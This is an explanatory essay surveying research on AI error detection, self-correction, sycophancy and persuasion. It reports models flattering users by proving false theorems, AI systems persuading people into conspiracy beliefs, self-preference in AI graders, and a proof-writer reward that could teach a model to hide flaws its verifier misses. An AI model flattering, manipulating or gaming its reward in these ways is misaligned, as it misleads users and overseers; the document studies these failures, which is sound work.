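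Even with a well-mixed barrel, testing can't give him the guarantee he wanted. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need 3,000 clean trials to support a rate below 0.1%. A billion rewrites would require a rate of one in a hundred billion, which would take 300 billion clean trials to support.

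Less ambitious guarantees are easier to get. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an AI agent that must pass a statistical test before it adopts any change to itself. The tests share a fixed "error budget", which limits the total risk of wrongly accepting a change, and their guarantees hold no matter when the testers look at the results. The paper notes that a self-changing agent undermines most ordinary guarantees, because it influences the data and even the evaluator that people use to judge it. The design therefore freezes the underlying model and lets the agent change only a small add-on and the software around the model. As a result, the tests can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces.

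An error budget directly addresses the 37% calculation. Suppose the total budget is 5% and the *k*th change gets a share proportional to 1/*k*². The first change gets about 3% and the thousandth about 0.000003%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of making any error stays within 5% whether or not the errors are independent. In common tests of this kind, the evidence required grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the permitted risk. The thousandth change would therefore need about five times as much evidence as the first, which is quite manageable.

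The budget limits only the risk of being wrong about whatever the test measures. Testing will soon reveal a change that makes the agent noticeably worse at its usual tasks. But if a change causes a disaster in one task out of a million, testers would need about three million tasks without a disaster to rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence, and those tasks would have to resemble the ones the agent meets later.

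## How well AI finds errors in human reasoning

To test how well an AI finds errors in human reasoning, testers need to know where the errors are. A proof checker can determine whether a formal proof is valid, and scientists sometimes admit mistakes in their papers. Historical records provide strong evidence against most conspiracy theories. Moral arguments may have no such standard, and without one the AI's score would be hard to interpret.

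### Proofs and answer keys

Mathematicians sometimes find errors when they formalize a proof, which means rewriting it in a language that a program can check line by line. Sébastien Gouëzel did this with a 2013 theorem by Vladimir Shchur about hyperbolic geometry and found a gap that made the proof invalid. The theorem was still true, and in *A Corrected Quantitative Version of the Morse Lemma* (2019) the two of them gave a new proof, which the program verified.

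A proof checker rejects every step it can't derive, including correct steps that the author skipped because they seemed obvious. The person formalizing the proof has to decide which rejections point to real errors, and also has to get the formal statement of the theorem right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, had an AI translate 18 mathematics problems into the formal language Lean, and warned that the translations might contain errors.

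Language models can check ordinary mathematical writing without this translation. Epoch AI used them to check FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, each with an answer that a program can mark. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid but waited for a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

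The corrected version came out in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. The hardest tier had a similar error rate, with 19 faulty problems out of 50. So models helped to find many mistakes that specialists had missed. It's less clear how good they were at this, because Epoch AI didn't report how many flags its human reviewers rejected or how many errors people found without a flag.

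Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. When the organisation fixed them, the models' scores all rose, but their ranking stayed about the same. This suggests that some correct answers had been marked wrong because of errors in the old key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier case, from January 2026, in which the fault was in the marking program. Re-marking the old answers showed that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem.

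When a strong model disagrees with an answer key, it makes sense to check both the model's answer and the key. But looking for disagreements won't catch errors that the model shares with the problem's author, so the 42% could be an underestimate.

### Known errors in scientific papers

Research papers are harder to check than answer keys because they mix mathematics with data, references and prose. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test in which Liu and Shah put one technical error into each of 13 computer science papers. Language models found 7 of the 13 errors.

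In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on real errors in research papers. They collected the errors from withdrawal notices and from comments on PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published papers, and kept only those that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. Their benchmark, SPOT, contains 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors (its recall), and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched one of them (its precision).

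The precision measure is stricter than it looks, because Son and colleagues counted any reported error as false if it wasn't on their list. The two percentages imply that o3 reported roughly 315 errors, nearly four per paper. A flawless checker that reported all 91 listed errors and four genuine small slips in each paper would have a precision of only 22%.

However, most of the accusations were probably false. Experts examined what o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reported about withdrawn papers in mathematics and materials science, and found only one genuine mistake that wasn't on the list: a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. In one mathematics paper, a gap in the central argument invalidated most of the results, but both models criticised only Section 3, the one part that the gap didn't affect. In a chemistry example, o3 saw a contradiction between acid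 concentrations of 0.2 and 0.006–0.016 moles per litre, but the first was the concentration before mixing and the second was the concentration in the final mixture.

### From 6% to 83%

Later in 2025, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues reported much better results with OpenAI's GPT-5 in *To Err Is Human*. They ran a checker on 2,500 papers from three leading AI conferences and journals. One call to GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and another reviewed each reported mistake to remove false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

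To measure precision, the researchers examined all 316 errors the checker reported in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. To measure recall, they inserted 90 errors into copies of five papers that members of the team had co-written. The checker found 60% of the inserted errors.

The checker objected to a step in one paper's proof that its method for summarising networks never gives two different networks the same summary. A human reviewer then showed that the theorem is false by building a counterexample, which readers can verify for themselves. It uses two networks, each with two unconnected points, labelled 0 and 2 in the first network and 1 and 3 in the second. The paper's conditions allow a processing step that turns 0 and 2 into 1 and 3, and vice versa. The method pools the labels from before and after this step, so both networks get the summary {0, 1, 2, 3}.

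Many of the false alarms had simple causes. The software that converted one paper into text dropped a square root sign, so the authors' correct rate of 1/√*n* became 1/*n*, and the checker flagged a formula they never wrote. The checker also flagged another paper's use of *Z* for a list of probabilities, apparently because other papers use *Z* for something else, although the authors had clearly defined the symbol.

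The rise in precision from 6.1% to 83.2% doesn't measure how much the models improved, because precision also tends to be higher when errors are common. Bianchi and colleagues counted typos and wrong cross-references as errors, and published papers seem to contain many of them. The researchers also judged for themselves whether the reported errors were real, in a sample limited to papers where the checker had already reported something potentially serious.

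The checker was not as good at judging which mistakes mattered. The human reviewers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive. The checker missed 24 of these and labelled 14 others substantive. It proposed repairs for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 repairs were correct. The paper reports a success rate of 75.8%, which counts only the proposed repairs. The rate across all 240 mistakes is about 65%.

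### Newer systems and the price of false alarms

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues at Google (2026) selected 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 SPOT papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, while their own system, PAT, found 89.7%. PAT divides a paper into parts, gives the harder parts more computing time, and combines the reports, using web searches to catch invented references. In a paper on dual Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim about certain maps, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

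Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with the original 21.1%, but warn that the grading had changed. The comparison is also misleading because the 21.1% covers every kind of error in SPOT, including duplicated images, which o3 was very bad at detecting. Son and colleagues reported that o3 caught 62.6% of the errors within four attempts when only equations and proofs were counted. The newer models may also have seen the papers' retraction notices, in training or through PAT's web searches, and the test measured only recall.

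A better indication of PAT's usefulness comes from two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, which offered it to authors before they submitted their papers. PAT, then running on an older model, reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and 857 authors answered a survey. Over 90% of respondents at each conference found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML said it was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Both can be true because an author who knows her proof well can dismiss a bad criticism in a few minutes, and one good criticism may save the paper. About 12% of respondents at STOC and 35% at ICML said PAT had found a theoretical problem that took more than an hour to fix. However, authors who had a good experience may have been more likely to reply.

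Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms more systematically in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave twelve AI reviewers both the altered copies and clean ones. The errors ranged from a change in a number's second decimal place to an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper.

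Results depended heavily on the model and on what the researchers asked it to do. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The same Gemini model found 55.2% in Google's test, but Google had asked for a detailed report of errors. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's score on the astrophysics papers to 37.3%. They also raised the score of Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, from 28.8% to 61.0%. Claude Code had the same tools both times, but it only read the papers when given the short request, whereas with the detailed instructions it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check calculations.

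The team's own system, SKEPTHICAL, found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics, the highest score in that field. Much of its lead came from citation errors. It had to open each cited paper and compare it with the claim, and it caught 46.7% of these errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did. In machine learning, the requirement to check cited papers gave SKEPTHICAL no clear advantage, probably because the models had already learned more of that field's literature.

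Models also miss errors in legal citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that models nearly always noticed when a lawyer's or judge's citation named the wrong case. In court opinions, however, they caught only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hardest errors, where the case was right but the cited page didn't support the claim. They often accepted a passage because it was on the same topic as the claim. When instructed to stick more closely to the cited page, the models caught more errors but also rejected more valid citations.

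For most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested on the clean scientific papers, fewer than 10% of accusations were clearly false. Accusations about mathematics were false more often, at 30% in the astrophysics papers and 67% in the machine learning papers across the leading systems. The researchers judged these mathematical accusations with SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module, so a fault in that module could have made SKEPTHICAL look better and its competitors worse.

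Experimenters know exactly where inserted errors are, but authors may make different mistakes from those that experimenters or language models invent. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test with 100 errors planted in ten papers, calls this its most important limitation. These studies also all concentrate on objective mistakes. Competent reviewers often disagree about whether a paper's question was worth asking, or whether its evidence is strong enough for its conclusion.

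### Changing false beliefs

Some researchers have tested whether an AI can correct people's beliefs, rather than errors in a paper. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

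The result was a surprise because many psychologists had thought that evidence would largely fail to persuade people who believe in conspiracy theories. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. The conversations did not reduce belief in the few conspiracies in the study that had really happened.

Later experiments supported the finding and helped to explain it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues reported in 2025 that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In *Just the Facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the AI lost its effect when they told it not to use factual evidence. The AI seems to have succeeded because it could answer each person's reasons with relevant facts, which a general leaflet can't do.

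These experiments are weak evidence of error detection, though. The researchers had instructed the AI to argue against the belief, so it mostly didn't have to work out whether the belief was false. This matters because AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue either for or against it. A version without OpenAI's safeguards increased belief about as much as it reduced it, and the standard version had similar effects.

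The paper also reports two remedies. A second conversation, in which the AI corrected what it had said, reversed the new beliefs. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, which gave the truth some advantage that it lacked without the instruction.

### When the user brings the mistake

In the cases described so far, the AI was told to look for errors or to argue against a belief. In ordinary use, people often ask for help with something they already believe, and the AI has to notice any error without being told to look for one. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, makes the AI less likely to notice.

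*BrokenMath* (2025) tested various models for sycophancy by asking them to prove false theorems. The researchers had a language model turn theorems from advanced mathematics competitions into plausible but false versions, which an expert then verified. In a much easier example, the true statement that *n*² + *n* is always even could become the false claim that it is always divisible by 4. A careful model would refuse to prove this after trying *n* = 1 and getting 2, but a sycophantic one would write out a proof anyway. GPT-5, the best model in the study, went along with the false statement 29% of the time.

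A polished but flawed proof of a false theorem can leave the user worse off than before. She already believed the theorem without proof, and now she has an argument that seems to support it. If she lacked the skill to see that the theorem was false, she may also lack the skill to find the hidden flaw.

A newer benchmark, SOOHAK, includes 99 flawed problems among its 439. Some contain contradictions, and others omit information needed to solve them. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw. According to The Decoder's *Math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution*, none of the models tested did so for even half of the flawed problems. GLM-5, an open-weight model, came closest, beating both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were much better known as problem solvers. Models in the Qwen3 family caught fewer than 3% of the flaws. Larger models and longer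 reasoning improved scores on ordinary problems but not on flawed ones. The most recent models may do better, but these results are a reason not to assume so just because they are better at mathematics.

Not all of these failures are sycophancy. Anyone who sets a problem implies that it has an answer, so a student in an exam would probably also try to produce one. To isolate sycophancy, an experimenter has to keep the reasoning the same and change only what the user seems to want. The resident with the speed limit letter could do this herself by submitting it once as her own and once as the work of a neighbour she disagrees with.

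She should be careful about simply asking the AI to find the flaw, because a sycophantic system may report one even if the letter is sound. The result would be a false alarm rather than a hidden error. If the verdict changes with what she seems to want, it is little evidence about the letter. A verdict that stays the same rules out this source of error, though the AI could still be consistently wrong.

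### Convincing and correct

Suppose the AI doesn't flatter the person whose reasoning it judges, and she finds the reasons for its verdict convincing. How much that should count in the verdict's favor depends on how convincing the AI would have been if it had been wrong.

Suppose that 80% of an AI's verdicts are right and that a person finds 90% of the right ones convincing. If she would find only 45% of the wrong ones convincing, a verdict that convinces her has about an 89% chance of being right. If she would find 90% of the wrong ones convincing, the chance is 80%, the same as for all the AI's verdicts, so her own judgement has added nothing.

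There is now good evidence that AI systems are very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters who had competed at world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

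The advantage seems to come from how fast an AI can produce information. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, experts could match it after some coaching. This is worrying for anyone who uses an AI as a judge, because a reader can check one claim properly but will probably take most of them on trust if the AI gives her thirty in a minute.

An earlier study also led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These studies mostly involved political questions, so the results may not apply to someone who asks about a gap in a proof. But a developer who trains a model to persuade people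 can't assume that its accuracy will also improve.

The resident can partly protect herself by asking the AI for the single strongest reason her letter is wrong and then checking it. In her case, that would be the accident figures from similar roads, which she can look up. Asking for one reason makes her less likely to be persuaded by the sheer number of arguments.

### Moral and philosophical disputes

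If the AI instead objects to the value judgement in her letter, she has no figures to look up. But parts of a moral argument can still be correct or incorrect, and an AI can help with those.

Suppose a man believes that it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a slight pleasure, that factory-farmed pigs suffer seriously, that bacon gives him only a slight pleasure, and that he does nothing wrong by buying it. An AI could point out that these beliefs conflict if buying bacon causes some of the suffering. It could then look for evidence about whether one customer's purchases affect how many pigs farmers raise. If they do, he has to give something up, but logic alone doesn't determine what. He might stop buying bacon, or he might decide that the suffering of pigs matters less than he thought. If the AI tells him which to choose, it goes beyond reporting the inconsistency and adds a moral view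 of its own.

Researchers can also test an AI's moral verdicts for consistency without knowing the right answers. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues asked language models about moral conflicts between two people, presenting each conflict from both sides. In 48% of the cases, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong. If one of the two was at fault, at least one of those answers was mistaken. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, since a system that always sided with the older person would pass this test.

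Popularity is an even weaker test. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to compare GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Participants rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. These ratings measure how the advice struck them, and AI systems are persuasive on other subjects, so it would be odd to treat the ratings as evidence that the advice was right.

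Expert opinion is a better guide in principle, but experts disagree about many of the questions that people most want to settle. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 59% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that free will is compatible with determinism, and about 11% accepted or leaned towards the view that there is no free will. An AI that gave the majority answer might have understood the arguments, or it might have learned which answer philosophers tend to give. Nobody could conclude from the survey alone that an AI giving the minority answer was wrong.

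Old moral disputes are a limited test of whether an AI can find errors in human reasoning. Many educated people once got slavery wrong, but current models have learned from text written long after most people made up their minds about it, so condemning it for good reasons is easy for them. Developers could train a model only on texts from before 1800, though they would still have to grade its conclusions by present-day moral views. Few people would object to this for slavery, but someone who thinks present-day views about animals or punishment are badly mistaken would have no reason to accept the grades on those subjects.

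An AI may nevertheless give someone a good moral argument. If it points out a consideration she had overlooked, and she still finds it important after hearing the best reply, she has a reason to change her mind that doesn't depend on the AI's reliability. That reason still depends on her own judgement, which a fluent argument can sway. She could ask the AI to argue the other side just as hard in a separate conversation and see whether she changes her mind again. If she does, she has learned more about how persuasive the AI is than about which side is right.

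## How well AI finds its own errors

If the resident doubts the AI's verdict on her letter, the easiest response is to type "are you sure?", but the first careful experiments suggested that this was unlikely to help. In 2023, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again without outside feedback.

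On GSM8K, a set of school word problems in arithmetic, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on these problems, but on a multiple-choice test of common sense it dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Many wrong options in that test look somewhat relevant, and the researchers thought the request for a review pushed the model towards one of them. After two rounds, every model scored lower on every test than at the start. The researchers concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

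### Why earlier results looked better

Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction on the same tests. The 2023 researchers could reproduce those gains only by using the answer key to end the review as soon as the model got the answer right. GPT-3.5's score then rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the word problems and from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions.

The answer key keeps the model from changing right answers and shows it which answers are wrong. Knowing that an answer is wrong helps a lot on a multiple-choice test. Each common-sense question has five options. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each rejected answer with a random choice from the options it hadn't tried, its accuracy would have reached 87.9% after two rounds. So nearly all of the rise to 89.7% could have come from guessing.

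Other gains from self-correction had come from improving a poor first attempt. In one task, a model had to write a text using a given list of concepts, and the prompt asking it to review its answer explained the task better than the original prompt did. When the researchers put the better explanation into the original prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

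They also tested debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Debate raised GPT-3.5's score on the word problems from 76.7% to 83.0%, using nine responses per question. Generating nine answers separately, without any criticism, and taking the most common one raised the score to 88.2%.

### What a second look gains and loses

A review can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones. Suppose that a share *a* of a model's first answers is right, and that the review repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *h* of the right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

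(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, used this formula to analyse 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. But about 89% of its first answers were right, so it spoiled 159 answers and corrected only 122, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. At those rates, a review improves a model's accuracy only if that accuracy starts below about 86.5%.

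The smaller Llama-3.1-8B also corrected 35% of its errors, on GSM8K, and changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose by 25.5 points because it started at just 17.4%. That start is suspiciously low, since Meta, which makes the model, reported about 84% on the same test when the model wrote out its working. Much of the gain may therefore have come from a second chance to work through the problems properly, as with the badly explained writing task.

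The formula means that a more accurate model has to be a more careful reviewer. If a model is right 95% of the time and corrects 35% of its errors, reviewing its answers improves its accuracy only if it changes fewer than about 1.8% of its right answers to wrong ones.

Across all the models Zhang compared, review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of inferring causes from correlations. Some of these figures come from incomplete records, and the way the software worked affected others. For example, one model's GSM8K score didn't change, partly because the software kept the first answer unless the model's output included an explicit request for a change.

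The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for reviewing the same first answers to the yes-or-no questions. All five lowered average accuracy, but the neutral one lowered it least, and forceful encouragement to switch made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. If the resident wants the model to check its answer, she should ask without suggesting that the answer was wrong.

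Self-correction works much better when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* included a puzzle of this kind, in which a model must assign true or false to each statement in a set so that every condition on a list holds. The model can check a solution by going through the list once. Across five models, review removed about 66% of errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

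On expert-level exam questions, which are harder to check, reviews spoiled more right answers and the gains were uneven. DeepSeek V3.1 gained 6.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 7, but the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained only about one. It corrected 10.6% of its answers and spoiled 9.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. *MatSciBench* (2025) found a net loss on materials science problems, where five models without extended reasoning improved 233 answers by reviewing them and worsened 342. Checking one of these solutions often takes nearly the same knowledge and care as solving the problem. This is also true of the resident's letter, because to check whether a fall in accidents supports her conclusion, the AI has to make the same kind of judgement it made the first time.

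### The same error in two places

A model may leave its own error uncorrected because it doesn't know enough to see it, or because it doesn't use what it knows on its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's reply. In the first version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 3 for 1 + 1, and the model replies. In the second, the user only asks the question. The experimenter writes the wrong answer into the model's reply, as if the model had produced it, and the model continues from there. The error is worded identically in both versions, and only the markers showing whose turn it is are different.

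Tsui then compared how often the model reached the right answer in the two versions. If it does so 90% of the time when the error is the user's and 30% when the error is its own, it has lost two-thirds of the ability it has just shown. Tsui calls this fraction the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (success with its own error) / (success with the user's error)

The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 word problems with planted errors, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that language models actually made. The table gives the average share of correct final answers for 14 open-weight models without special training in long reasoning. The last column shows the results when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

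| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Model's reply plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%. Two commercial models from Anthropic also had blind spots, Claude 3.5 Haiku at 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 41.4%. Sonnet 4 got 99.7% of the trivial questions right when the user had made the mistake, but only 42.7% when the mistake was in its own reply. The experiment is hard to repeat on most commercial models because outsiders can't write the beginning of their replies.

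Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. People who write example answers for an AI to imitate rarely leave in a mistake and then correct it. In several widely used training sets, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in the first set and 170 in the second. Tsui retrained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from the first set, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model improved on mathematics even though over 98% of the examples were about other subjects, so it had probably learned a habit of correcting mistakes rather than new facts.

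The 64.5% should be read with caution because, as Tsui acknowledges, the design can't separate who wrote the error from whose turn it is. A user's message always calls for a reply, but a model may stop when its own reply already contains an answer. Every item in the benchmark also contains an error, so it can't measure whether adding "Wait" might lead a model to abandon right answers too, as the requests for review did in 2023.

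The most important limit is that changing the apparent author seems to fix only a few of the errors a model makes by itself, though the blind spot is large for errors that somebody else planted. Tsui showed each of three small models mistakes it had made and left uncorrected, as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

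In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment that partly deals with the problem of the finished reply. They put a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and always asked the model to audit that reasoning. In some versions they also repeated the wrong step outside the reasoning, as a message from the user, the output of a tool, or a note in the system's memory. They counted a success only if the model explicitly identified the step as wrong.

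With the audit request alone, Qwen2.5-72B did this in 16.7% of the arithmetic tasks, compared with 70% when the same step also appeared as a memory note. The note raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 53.3% to 93.3%. Repeating the step inside the model's own reasoning hardly helped, so directing the models to the right place was not enough. Telling Qwen2.5-72B that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made it do worse.

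However, the final answers barely improved. The models had often recalculated correctly without mentioning the wrong step, so a reader would find a false statement followed by a right answer that didn't depend on it. Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which the model had at first ignored the error, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in normal use. Each setting also had only 30 tasks. They used Qwen2.5-72B as the grader, including for its own work, though a second grader mostly agreed with it.

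The resident could try a version of this by pasting the AI's verdict into a new conversation and presenting it as someone else's opinion. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing work in a separate session to avoid the blind spot, but does not measure whether this works. The figures for natural errors suggest that it probably wouldn't help her much.

### Models that reason at length

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These reasoning models often stop partway and try another approach, and Tsui found that they had little or no blind spot for their own errors. One of them, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model retrained on reasoning by DeepSeek's R1, solved 91.6% of the word problems when the error was its own and 88.9% when it was the user's. In a small check by Chen and colleagues, R1 identified the wrong step every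 time, wherever it appeared.

The change isn't complete, since a smaller Llama model with the same kind of retraining still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions. Qwen3-30B, also a reasoning model, identified the faulty step in 53.3% of tasks when the step appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 83.3% when the step also appeared as a memory note. All the models in the two experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so neither includes the leading systems of 2026.

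Asking a reasoning model to check a finished answer seems to add little. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared 11 methods of self-correction and found that they gave reasoning models only marginal gains for the extra time they took. In Zhang's data, the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers on GSM8K but changed 31 right ones to wrong. This is likely because reasoning models have already done most of the reviewing they can by the time they answer.

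This progress doesn't show that a model can learn to correct itself without outside help. Developers commonly train reasoning models on problems with known answers and reward them for correct answers. A habit of doubting a calculation survives this training if it leads to more correct answers. Access to an answer key made the early experiments misleading, but using one in training is fine because the user doesn't need it. However, the model learns when to doubt itself on problems whose answers can be checked, so its success there is weaker evidence of how well it corrects itself on other problems.

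### Training a model to check its own proofs

Proofs are harder to mark than sums because many have no final answer to compare with a key, and a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the five-step method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and find the faults in them.

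1. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had an existing model write some. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
2. They trained a verifier, a model that lists the faults in a proof and gives it a score. The closer its score was to the mathematicians' score, the higher its reward.
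3. This left a loophole, because a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. So mathematicians also scored a sample of the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.
4. They trained a proof writer, using the verifier's score as its reward.
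5. They had the proof writer add an assessment of its own proof, and rewarded it for the accuracy of that assessment as well.

Step 5 was necessary because the proof writer tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them. Its reward, provided that it used the required format, became

0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*m*

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score that the proof writer gives itself, and *m* is a rating of how well its assessment justifies that score. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a proof writer that claims a perfect score gets nothing, while one that accurately explains the flaw gets 0.24. A good proof with an accurate assessment earns the full 1. Admitting a fault therefore pays better than hiding it, and repairing the fault first pays best.

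But the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which isn't quite the same as accuracy. If the verifier overlooks a fatal flaw and gives the proof 1, a proof writer that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 gets a reward of 0.76, while one that doesn't report it gets 1. Training would then teach the proof writer to make the same mistake as the verifier.

Human judgement entered the training through the scoring rules and the scores given to proofs and criticisms. Later the researchers replaced the mathematicians' scoring with an automatic procedure. The verifier examined each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked each reported fault several times and took a majority vote. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no check found a real fault, it received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians.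 They used no human scores in the last two rounds of training, but they report that the automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the most promising ones until a proof passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

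This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn to assess its own reasoning, at least in competition mathematics. The grading by mathematicians matters a great deal because some of the other results are less independent. In step 3, for instance, the average quality score of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier gave those scores, and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from it.

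The 64 checks also aren't independent. If each had an independent 20% chance of catching a certain flaw, a proof with that flaw would pass them all less than once in a million times. But if the model doesn't recognise the flaw, the proof will pass every time. The same model writes and checks the proofs in this search, and each round of training started the proof writer as a copy of the verifier, so the writer and checker quite likely share misunderstandings. Correct proofs passed all 64 checks, but that doesn't show how many wrong ones would.

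### Whether a second model helps

A different model might not share the misunderstanding. It would at least avoid self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output when grading. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) described this tendency and distinguished it from self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own output from that of people or other models. A model can favour its own output without recognising it, for example if it rates a certain style of explanation highly and also writes in that style. Hiding the author's name wouldn't remove that preference.

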